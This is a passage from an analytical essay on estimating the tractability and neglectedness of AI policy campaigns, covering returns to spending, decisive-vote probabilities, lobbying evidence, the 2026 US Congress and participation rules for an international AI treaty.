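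Thomas Kwa argued more broadly in 2022 that most problems funders consider should lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline is a problem for which doubling the resources solves 10 per cent in expectation. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than this on most problems that are solvable in principle, including very hard ones such as starting a colony on Mars. If he is right, the claim that one cause is 300 times as important as another but 100 times less tractable is much stronger than it appears.

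The argument depends on logarithmic returns, and Kwa allows for exceptions. Returns may depart sharply from a logarithm, the goal may be impossible, or nobody may know how to approach it. He mentions teleportation, which may be physically impossible and which nobody knows how to start working on. In the box model, if a problem is certainly solvable, doubling spending can have as little as a 1 per cent chance of success only if y is about 10³⁰ times current spending, which is far more money than exists. Very low tractability in the model therefore has to come from doubt that the goal is achievable at all. Such doubt is common in politics. A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of being achievable at any price has a hundredth of the tractability it would otherwise have, and loses 4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

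### Evidence from whole fields

Uncertainty about one threshold smooths only the expected returns, and the actual result is still all or nothing. A field with many separate problems can have returns that are actually smooth, as Cotton-Barratt's theoretical essay explained. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looks for this pattern in data. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly over time. He cites Nicholas Rescher's 1978 finding that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries had grown linearly, and the roughly steady number of new drugs approved in the United States each year despite rapidly growing research budgets.

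Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker than it looks. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied citations among 213 million publications. They found that the number of publications grew exponentially while an index of knowledge grew linearly, with changes of pace around major breakthroughs. However, the index is the difference between two measures of entropy, and the entropy of a set of papers can't exceed the logarithm of the number of papers. When publications grow exponentially, such an index could hardly grow faster than linearly, whatever happened to knowledge.

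Kwa relies partly on mathematics, where a roughly constant share of open conjectures seems to be proved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, examined 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been settled. They could not reject the hypothesis that conjectures are proved at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year. If mathematical effort grew by 2 per cent a year, about as fast as the number of new conjectures, each doubling of effort would have settled roughly 30 per cent of those still open. But they found that they had too little data to distinguish this pattern from several others, and their list, taken from Wikipedia, probably omits many conjectures that were proved quickly.

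The logarithmic law also fits less well when a field is new or nearly exhausted. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, with people working on all the unsolved ones at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work would halve as the total rose from 1,000 units to 2,000. In the simulation it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the field was running out of problems. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt also cites work suggesting that returns in young fields are closer to a square root, which diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns. Campaigning for AI laws is a young field, and none of these datasets covers legislation.

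### Where the smoothing fails

Sometimes people know the least that solving a problem could cost. Cotton-Barratt's example is the search for a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease first appeared. Nobody had yet spent anything on it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have solved a problem that required getting doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. In general, if a task combines a predictable part with a part of unknown difficulty, people can think the total cost is most likely to be just above the cost of the predictable part.

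Suppose a licensing law needs $50 million of routine work on drafting, hearings and lobbying, plus an unknown amount between $1 million and $1 billion to overcome resistance. Spending the first $50 million creates no chance of passing the law. Spending the next $50 million raises the chance to 57 per cent, and another $100 million adds only 16 percentage points. A funder who ranked the campaign by how little others had spent would rate it highest at the start, when extra money couldn't yet pass the law.

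If the range of plausible difficulty is narrow, past failed spending can raise the chance that the next dollar succeeds, even without a minimum cost. This is the opposite of what neglectedness implies. After z dollars have been spent without success, the chance that one more dollar succeeds is 1 ÷ [z × ln(y/z)], where y is the upper limit of the range. This chance falls until spending reaches about 37 per cent of y, then rises because little of the plausible range remains. With a range of $10 million to $10 billion, it starts to rise at $3.7 billion, which most campaigns would never reach. But if the highest plausible difficulty is less than about 2.7 times the lowest, the chance rises throughout the range. This happens with a range of $80 million to $200 million: the next million has a 1.4 per cent chance of success after $100 million of failure, 2.3 per cent after $150 million and 10 per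 cent after $190 million.

A funder may know that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate but have no idea what it would cost to win them. The 60-vote rule matters most when campaigners also know roughly where each senator stands. If a licensing bill has 56 firm supporters and ten other senators who will each decide independently, it needs four of those ten votes. When each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of voting yes, the bill has about a 1 per cent chance of passing. Raising each senator's chance to 20 per cent raises the bill's chance to 12 per cent, and raising it to 30 per cent raises the bill's chance to 35 per cent. The second increase adds about twice as much as the first, so returns increase at this stage, although they diminish later as the bill becomes likely to pass. Uncertainty has smoothed out the step in this example, but the resulting curve is not logarithmic. Real senators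 also influence each other, which could make the curve flatter or steeper.

Finally, the goal may be impossible. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt says to account for this by multiplying the value of the work by the best current estimate of the probability that success is possible. Failure lowers that probability. For example, campaigners might begin with an even chance that a law is achievable for between $10 million and $10 billion or not achievable at any price. They should then put the chance that it is achievable at 40 per cent after spending $100 million without success, and at 25 per cent after $1 billion. After the first $100 million, the next million has a 0.09 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 0.22 per cent if the law were certain to be achievable.

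Failure is also ambiguous, because a campaign may have lost through bad tactics. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone facing a problem that is either easy or hard, who can spend resources to think up new approaches that are each either sound or flawed. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones if the difficulty is unknown, but never returns to abandoned ones if it is known. Cotton-Barratt's model treats all spending as alike, so a funder who applies it to a licensing campaign should ask whether the $100 million already spent tested the approach now proposed. The model also treats D as fixed, although opponents of a law may spend more when its supporters do.

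### A licensing law and a treaty

The model still fits the campaign for national licensing tolerably well, because the proposals differ widely and a funder could reasonably be uncertain by a factor of a hundred about the cost of success. Log-uniform difficulty is a fair starting point, with a discount for the chance that no amount of campaigning would be enough, for instance because the President would veto any such law. However, Cotton-Barratt designed the model for problems without close precedents. Congress considers regulatory bills every year, and their record may be a better guide than a guess at x and y.

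The fit will get worse if a bill advances. Once it has a settled text and a list of undecided senators, a funder will know much more about what remains to be done, and the curve may turn upwards. It would then be better to follow Moorhouse's advice for all-or-nothing problems and estimate directly how much the grant would change the chance of success.

With a treaty among a few states, the cost of success is probably even more uncertain, which favours the model. The greater difficulty is that one indispensable government may refuse on any terms. Suppose a treaty works only if all five countries join, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of joining. Raising one country's chance to 70 per cent raises the treaty's chance of success by 1.3 percentage points. If the other four countries each had a 90 per cent chance, the same work would add 6.6 points. Diplomatic work in one country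 becomes more valuable as work in the others succeeds, so low spending so far is a poor reason to expect high returns.

Uncertainty about the threshold may also affect how much states contribute. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports experiments in which groups always provided a shared good when they knew exactly how much it required. When they didn't, contributions became more erratic and groups generally did worse, especially if they also didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. McBride (2009) tested a theory in which wider uncertainty increases contributions to a sufficiently valuable good and reduces them otherwise, and found only limited support. People did contribute more when they thought their own share was likely to be decisive. Uncertainty about the threshold may therefore smooth a funder's expected returns while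 making governments less willing to contribute.

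## How much can one campaign change the chance that a law passes?

Moorhouse advised funders with an all-or-nothing goal to estimate directly how much a grant would change the chance of success. For a law, that change depends on how likely the grant is to decide whether the law passes and on how much opponents spend to stop it.

### The chance of being decisive

Moral philosophers have studied small contributions to large outcomes, though usually through examples about shopping rather than lobbying. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who has no idea how many other people will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of bringing the day's total to a multiple of 25, and if she does, the butcher orders 25 more chickens. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken,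 which is also the average effect of a purchase. Her expected effect is the same for any crate size, since a crate of T chickens gives her a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens.

Whether a buyer is decisive depends on the final total, not her place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying at home, so all 25 are decisive. If 67 people buy, none of them is, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. Similarly, if a bill needs 60 votes and gets exactly 60, every senator who voted for it is decisive, but if it gets 63, none is.

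For this reason Kagan rejects crediting each contributor with an equal share of the result. If five people save 25 lives in a rescue that needed only four people, equal shares would credit the fifth with five lives, although that person changed nothing and could have saved someone else. *Against neglectedness* also uses equal shares, so it overstates each supporter's effect whenever a campaign has more support than it needs.

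Kagan allows an exception when someone reliably tells the shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, because her purchase then has no expected effect on the butcher's orders. He thinks such cases are rare, but Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks people often know enough to be in a similar position. He describes a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. One more sale would have an expected effect of one T-shirt only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing that threshold, and anyone who knows the sales history can see that the chance is far smaller.

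Budolfson argues that real supply chains work in much the same way, since some meat goes to waste at every stage and this waste absorbs small changes in demand. Even a small buffer is enough to absorb them if it is reliable. He concludes that the chance of being decisive depends somewhat on the number of people involved but much more on how far the current total is from the nearest threshold.

Julia Nefsky questions an earlier step in Kagan's argument, the claim that such cases always contain a threshold. Kagan discusses a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which supposedly adds too little current for the victim to notice. He argues that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, because otherwise the victim would report no pain with all 1,000 on. Nefsky objects that he too quickly dismisses the possibility that harm can build up without any single switch making a difference.

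Her objection has little force against a count of Senate votes, where the threshold is exact. It matters more earlier in a campaign, because there may be no number of letters at which one more changes a senator's mind. Budolfson's objection applies directly to the vote count, because campaigners who win a 46th vote for a bill that needs 60 know that they are still well short.

### Evidence from elections

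Elections offer a way to compare Kagan's estimate with Budolfson's. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used state polls to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the result (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). For each state, they multiplied the probability that the winner would need that state by the probability that, if so, its vote would be tied. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

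About 130 million people voted that year, so the average chance was of the same order of magnitude as one divided by the number of voters, which is consistent with Kagan's argument. But the differences between states support Budolfson. In Gelman (2016), the estimates for that year's election range from 1 in a million in the closest states to almost zero in states such as Vermont and Wyoming. Wyoming has the smallest population of any state, so its voters would be among the most powerful if the size of the electorate mattered most.

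Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), has proved a lower limit on the chance that one vote decides an election. The proof applies only to elections with a single level, which excludes the electoral college, and assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The reasoning is roughly that, with n voters, the underdog wins in about n/2 of the possible counts, and the probabilities of those counts add up to q, the underdog's chance of winning. If the peak is on the favourite's side, counts become less likely the further they go in the underdog's favour, so a near-tie is at least as likely as the average count in which the underdog wins. The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least about 2q/n, which is 1 in 5 million for an election with a million voters and an underdog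 who has a 10 per cent chance.

Kagan's estimate is therefore roughly right for contests that are still open, while Budolfson's criticism applies to nearly settled ones. A funder has to decide which kind of contest a particular bill faces.

If a campaign raises one senator's chance of voting yes by 10 percentage points, the bill's chance of passing rises by 10 points multiplied by the probability that exactly 59 other senators vote yes. In the invented example of a bill with 56 firm supporters and ten undecided senators, that probability is about 4 per cent if each of the other nine undecided senators has a 10 per cent chance of voting yes. It is about 18 per cent if each has a 20 per cent chance and 27 per cent if each has a 30 per cent chance. The same campaign therefore raises the bill's chance about six times as much in the last case as in the first.

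### Opponents who spend money too

The models in the previous sections treat a law as something that takes a certain amount of effort, but opponents can change that amount. Economists often represent a struggle between two sides with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock:

p = a^r ÷ (a^r + b^r)

Here p is the supporters' chance of winning, a is their spending and b is their opponents' spending. The exponent r measures how strongly the result depends on who spends more. When r = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. As r increases, the bigger spender becomes more likely to win, and for very large r the curve approaches a step where the two sides spend the same.

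The table uses invented numbers, with b fixed at 100 units.

| Supporters' spending (a) | Chance of winning, r = 1 | Gain from one more unit, r = 1 | Chance of winning, r = 2 | Gain from one more unit, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.83 points | 1% | 0.20 points |
| 58 | 37% | 0.40 points | 25% | 0.65 points |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 points | 50% | 0.50 points |
| 200 | 67% | 0.11 points | 80% | 0.16 points |

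With r = 1, returns diminish from the start, so extra money helps most in the campaign that has spent least. With r = 2, returns increase until supporters have spent about 58 per cent as much as their opponents, and diminish after that. In that case, extra money does little for a small campaign against a well-funded opponent, even though the campaign looks highly neglected.

The gain from one more unit is r × p × (1 − p) ÷ a. In the framework's terms, 1/a corresponds to neglectedness and r × p × (1 − p) to tractability. Tractability is highest when the two sides are evenly matched and falls towards zero when either side is nearly certain to win. With r = 2, tractability is about 25 times as high at 100 units as at 10, which more than makes up for the tenfold fall in neglectedness. A funder who assumed constant tractability would therefore again choose the wrong campaign.

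Neglectedness also leaves out b, the opponents' spending. Suppose r = 1 and three campaigns have each spent 10 units, so the usual measure rates them as equally neglected. Another unit adds 2.5 points if opponents have also spent 10, 0.83 points if they have spent 100 and 0.10 points if they have spent 1,000. Adding opponents' spending to the total, as a funder might when judging how crowded a field is, would not fix the measure. Another unit adds the same 0.83 points whether opponents have spent 1 unit or 100, although the field is far less crowded in the first case.

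Opponents may also spend more when supporters do. If both sides have spent 100 units and opponents match every extra unit from supporters, the chance of success stays at 50 per cent. If opponents add only half a unit for each extra one, supporters gain half as much as they would with no response. A funder should therefore predict how much opponents will spend in response, as well as count what they have already spent.

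### What lobbying achieves

The formula would give two equally funded sides an even chance, but in practice a proposed law starts at a disadvantage. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues asked lobbyists which issues they were working on, then followed a random sample of 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. On about 60 per cent of them, policy did not change at all. That was a victory for the lobbyists defending the existing policy, but the campaigns for change on those issues had achieved nothing within four years.

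*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), by the Carnegie Mellon University economist Karam Kang, covers a wider range of proposals, including many that Congress never seriously considered. Kang identified 538 energy policies in bills before the Congress of 2007–08. Congress enacted 45 of them, or 8.4 per cent. Another 106 reached the floor of the House or Senate but did not become law, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber.

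Kang then estimated how much lobbying by energy companies and their trade associations had changed these results. On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying without competition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Opposing lobbies cancelled out 20 per cent of the direct effects.

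Even so, Kang estimated average returns of 137 to 152 per cent. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to an affected group, so changing its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points was worth at least $6 million to that group. The same reasoning applies to a funder who cares about the public. A $3 million campaign that raises a law's chance of passing by 1.2 points breaks even in expectation if the law would do $250 million worth of good, although the campaign will almost certainly not change whether the law passes.

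This figure may not apply directly to AI. Companies report their total lobbying spending but not how much they spend on each policy, so Kang inferred the split from a model in which each coalition keeps spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar of benefit. The high returns are therefore averages over all the lobbying, and the model assumes that the last dollar earned no profit. An extra dollar from a public-interest funder could still do a lot of good, because a law may benefit the public far more than it benefits any company that lobbies for it.

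Kang also measured only whether a policy passed. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) notes that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups may keep some policies off the agenda, and leaves the effect of lobbying on the content of bills to later research. The figure of 0.05 points could therefore understate the total influence of lobbying. Most energy provisions also attract far less public attention than AI does now, so money might matter either less or more for AI policy.

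Lobbying money may also be more effective on one side than on the other. A study of the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. This is only one bill, but the result is consistent with the general advantage of the status quo. The contest formula can account for this advantage by giving each opposing dollar more weight. If each side spends 100 units and r = 1, a weight of 11 lowers the chance of success from 50 to 8 per cent, which is close to the enactment rate in Kang's data. It also lowers the gain from one more unit of supporters' spending from 0.25 to 0.08 percentage points.

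Kang also found that each policy appeared in three different bills on average. A bill to promote energy production failed in 2008, for instance, but Congress moved its tax credit for solar power into the law that bailed out the financial industry. A campaign for an AI policy can likewise succeed even if the first bill to contain the policy fails.

### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats have 56 Senate seats, and NBC News estimates that they will hold 259 of the 435 House seats (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, 2026). A recount in Minnesota and two run-offs in Louisiana could still change the House total slightly (Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

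| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 41 to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 5 to spare |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

A large majority does not guarantee that a party will vote together. Stevenson recalls that Democrats needed all 60 members of their Senate coalition to advance the Affordable Care Act in 2009, and that President Clinton's health plan never reached a vote even though his party controlled Congress.

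Persuading one Republican senator can be much less likely to decide the outcome when a bill needs eleven Republican votes to override a veto than when it needs four to end debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 Republican senators are open to persuasion and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting a bill. Each would have a 22 per cent chance of being decisive if the bill needed four of their votes, but only a 0.13 per cent chance if it needed eleven. Persuading one of them would therefore matter about 170 times as much for ending debate as for overriding a veto. However, a public scare about AI could move many senators at once and make eleven votes much more likely than this calculation implies. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable.

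Democrats could also change the 60-vote rule, since the Senate sets its own procedure. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that the party is divided over this. Without the rule, a united party could pass an AI bill with five votes to spare, but the President could still veto it.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their critics have already spent heavily on electing the members who will cast these votes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First Action $80 million, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic.

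Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. These win rates are very weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

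The clearest direct fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The contest formula with r = 1 would have given the better-funded side a 65 per cent chance of winning, but Bores lost. One race can't refute a formula about probabilities, but the aftermath shows that spending by one side can provoke a response. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future's prominent part in the defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman also faced pressure from OpenAI employees after the race and withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

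Neither network fought hard for control of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First's money therefore did little to produce the Democratic majority. The group is more likely to have influence through particular members, such as Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and will now be able to draft federal ones.

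Support for a candidate doesn't secure that candidate's vote either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. If he is right, comparing each side's spending leaves out the strongest pressure on them. Opponents of a bill still have an easier task than supporters, because they can win by blocking it at any one stage.

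### Where extra effort could matter

A bill has to get through every stage, so its overall chance of passing is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing bill has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the Senate floor, a 30 per cent chance of then getting 60 votes and a 10 per cent chance of then surviving the President's opposition. Its overall chance is 1.5 per cent. Adding 10 percentage points to the chance at the first stage would raise the overall chance by 0.3 points. Adding them at the second stage would raise it by 0.5 points, and adding them at the third would raise it by 1.5 points, doubling it. If a 10-point increase costs the same at every stage, a funder would gain most by working on the stage where the bill is most likely to fail.

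Extra money would probably do the least good at the final House vote, because there are 41 votes to spare. Earlier decisions in the House are less certain. Most of the energy policies that Kang studied failed before they reached the floor, and Democrats have not yet decided which AI bills to advance. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without its Republican co-author. The bill could pass the House without him, but losing Republican sponsors would presumably make it harder to find four Republican votes in the Senate.

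Some bills could win those four votes. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote was procedural, and its supporters may not all back the final text. Still, 73 votes is more than the 60-vote threshold and the Senate majority needed to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act also has sponsors from both parties. A licensing law would impose much more on AI companies, so neither example is good evidence that it could win the same support.

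For licensing, the President is likely to be the greatest obstacle. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He has since suggested that he might work with Democrats on healthcare, but he resists anything that could hold back the AI industry. If he signed the bill, its supporters would not need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto, so addressing his objections may be worth more than seeking those votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March, though he thought it would be hard to do that and still satisfy their own voters.

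Supporters could also attach a policy to a law that the President wants for other reasons, as happened with the solar tax credit. Members of both parties are trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support the effort. A narrow AI safety provision might pass the same way. A licensing regime would be much harder to attach to another bill, and opponents would have good reason to check the bill for it.

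## When does a treaty need a minimum set of members to work?

If three of five states join a treaty, they may achieve all, most or none of its intended benefit, depending on how their contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer classified these possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied a similar classification to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

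### How contributions combine

In the simplest case, countries' contributions add up. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne slows global warming by about the same amount whichever country makes the cut.

Hirshleifer contrasted this with a circular island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everyone's safety depends on that dike. Barrett's example of this weakest-member rule is smallpox, which could have spread again from any country where it still circulated.

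Sometimes only the best effort counts. If several air-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile, one hit saves the city and further hits add nothing. Contributions may also need to reach a threshold to succeed, as votes for a bill do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five states hold 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of the world's capacity to train the most dangerous AI models, and that a treaty binding all five would do 1,000 units of good. The table shows the good done as they join in order of size. In the best-effort column, members are searching for a safety technique, and the largest state's effort is enough to find it. The last column uses a threshold of 75 per cent of capacity.

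| Members so far | Contributions add up | Weakest member | Best single effort | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% and 30% | 800 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First three | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First four | 960 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If contributions add up, the two largest states achieve 800 units by themselves. Under the weakest-member rule they achieve nothing, because the other three states are still free to train the models. The smallest state adds 40 units if contributions add up, but under the weakest-member rule it adds all 1,000 once the other four have joined.

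The rule also affects where a funder should work. Suppose each of the two largest states has an 80 per cent chance of joining and each of the others has a 30 per cent chance, all independently. If contributions add up, raising the largest state's chance by 10 percentage points is worth 50 units, and doing the same for the smallest is worth 4. Under the weakest-member rule, the same work is worth 2.2 units in the largest state and 5.8 in the smallest. Work is then most valuable in the states least likely to join, however little capacity they have.

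### Participation clauses and trade measures

A state that restricts its own industry first may lose business to states that wait. A minimum-participation clause specifies the ratifications a treaty needs before it comes into force, so a government can commit without the risk of being bound almost alone.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals to come into force. It did so in January 1989. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and, later, products that contained them.

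Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a treaty among the largest consumers was useful even before other countries joined. The danger was that production would move to non-members. The trade measures made moving less profitable, and each new member shrank the market outside the treaty. Barrett argues that the participation clause and the trade measures worked together, because a country gains more from joining once most of its trading partners have joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

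Other things helped too. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with their costs. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. The US government estimated that cutting consumption would benefit the country even if it acted alone. Montreal therefore shows that trade measures can support a treaty, but not that they could have been enough on their own.

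The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a far stricter clause, under which it comes into force only if all 44 named states ratify it. Each had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force.

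A clause that requires every state on a named list to ratify is hard to satisfy. If each of 44 states had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that all of them ratified and a 93 per cent chance that at least 40 did. Governments watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but each state on the list can still block the treaty by itself.

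The test-ban treaty may also do some good with much less participation than it needs to enter into force. In the quarter-century after 1998, only North Korea openly carried out nuclear tests, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates. States may have had other reasons not to test, such as their own moratoriums, so this restraint can't all be credited to the treaty. Members also can't demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. Still, a funder would probably be wrong to score it as a complete failure.

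### From signature to effect

Even a treaty that comes into force may not change what states do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make treaties in these fields more effective.

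Averages like these are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. If they join those they already intended to obey, comparing members with non-members makes treaties look more effective than they are. If a treaty also changes how non-members behave, as the test ban may have done, the comparison makes it look less effective than it is. The review doesn't rule out individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol, whose trade measures are a form of enforcement. But it is a strong reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work without a means of enforcement.

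A funder therefore shouldn't treat a signed treaty as a solved problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign raises the chance of a treaty being signed by 10 percentage points. Once signed, the treaty has a 50 per cent chance of coming into force. If it does, it has a 40 per cent chance of binding enough states, and if it binds enough, there is a 50 per cent chance that they obey it well enough. The campaign then raises the chance of solving the problem by only 1 percentage point. Treating the signature as success would overstate the campaign's value tenfold, or by 2 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

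### A ban on superintelligence

Among the AI proposals, the clearest case for near-universal membership comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some published models had already passed, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research, and the halt could last for decades.

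Some argue that a halt to AI development has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are rough and date from 2025.

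The draft assumes the weakest-member rule, because one superintelligence built anywhere could endanger everyone. But a partial treaty still has value if it delays superintelligence. The length of the delay depends on the most capable developer outside the treaty. In the five-state example, if the largest state has joined but the state with 30 per cent of capacity stays out, adding the three smallest states extends the delay very little.

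The value of a delay depends in turn on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Suppose the time needed is between six months and 50 years, and is as likely to fall between six months and one year as between one and two years, two and four years, and so on for each doubling. A two-year delay would then have a 30 per cent chance of being long enough, and a five-year delay a 50 per cent chance. Because the time needed is uncertain, a treaty between the United States and China would have a good part of the value of a global one, even if it only delayed everyone else rather than stopping them.

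The draft also addresses the problem of non-members with controls that resemble Montreal's trade measures. Only members could own or operate powerful AI chips, and members would control exports of the chips and the equipment for making them. This is feasible at present because few companies can make the chips, most of them in Taiwan. The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. It would need only these two states to begin, but it would need almost all states to succeed and relies on enforcement to expand its membership.

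The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect precedent for an AI treaty because companies that gave up ozone-damaging chemicals could sell substitutes, while a state that gives up advanced AI has no equivalent substitute. A reluctant government would join only if access to chips were worth more to it than what it hoped to gain by staying outside the treaty.

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI also wants a ban, and argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A ban in one country would stop only that country's developers, so a lasting prohibition faces the same weakest-member problem. An early national ban could still be valuable if it persuaded other governments to follow. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that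 AI must not cross.

### Would development move to non-members?

A partial treaty could also push AI development into other countries. Suppose the states that hold 80 per cent of capacity stop dangerous training, but a quarter of that work moves to non-members. If risks add up and the work is equally dangerous wherever it is done, the treaty prevents 60 per cent of the danger instead of 80. If moving makes the work more than four times as dangerous, perhaps because the new hosts have weaker security, the treaty does net harm. In general, the treaty does net harm when moving multiplies the work's danger by more than one divided by the share of members' work that moves.

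Chip controls would limit this movement, though how much would depend on how well they worked. Models that already exist are harder to contain. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Rules that bind only Western developers would not reach these models, and excluding China might encourage a rival bloc with its own standards. This does not mean that a partial treaty would achieve nothing, since it would still bind Western developers.

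### Verification and defection

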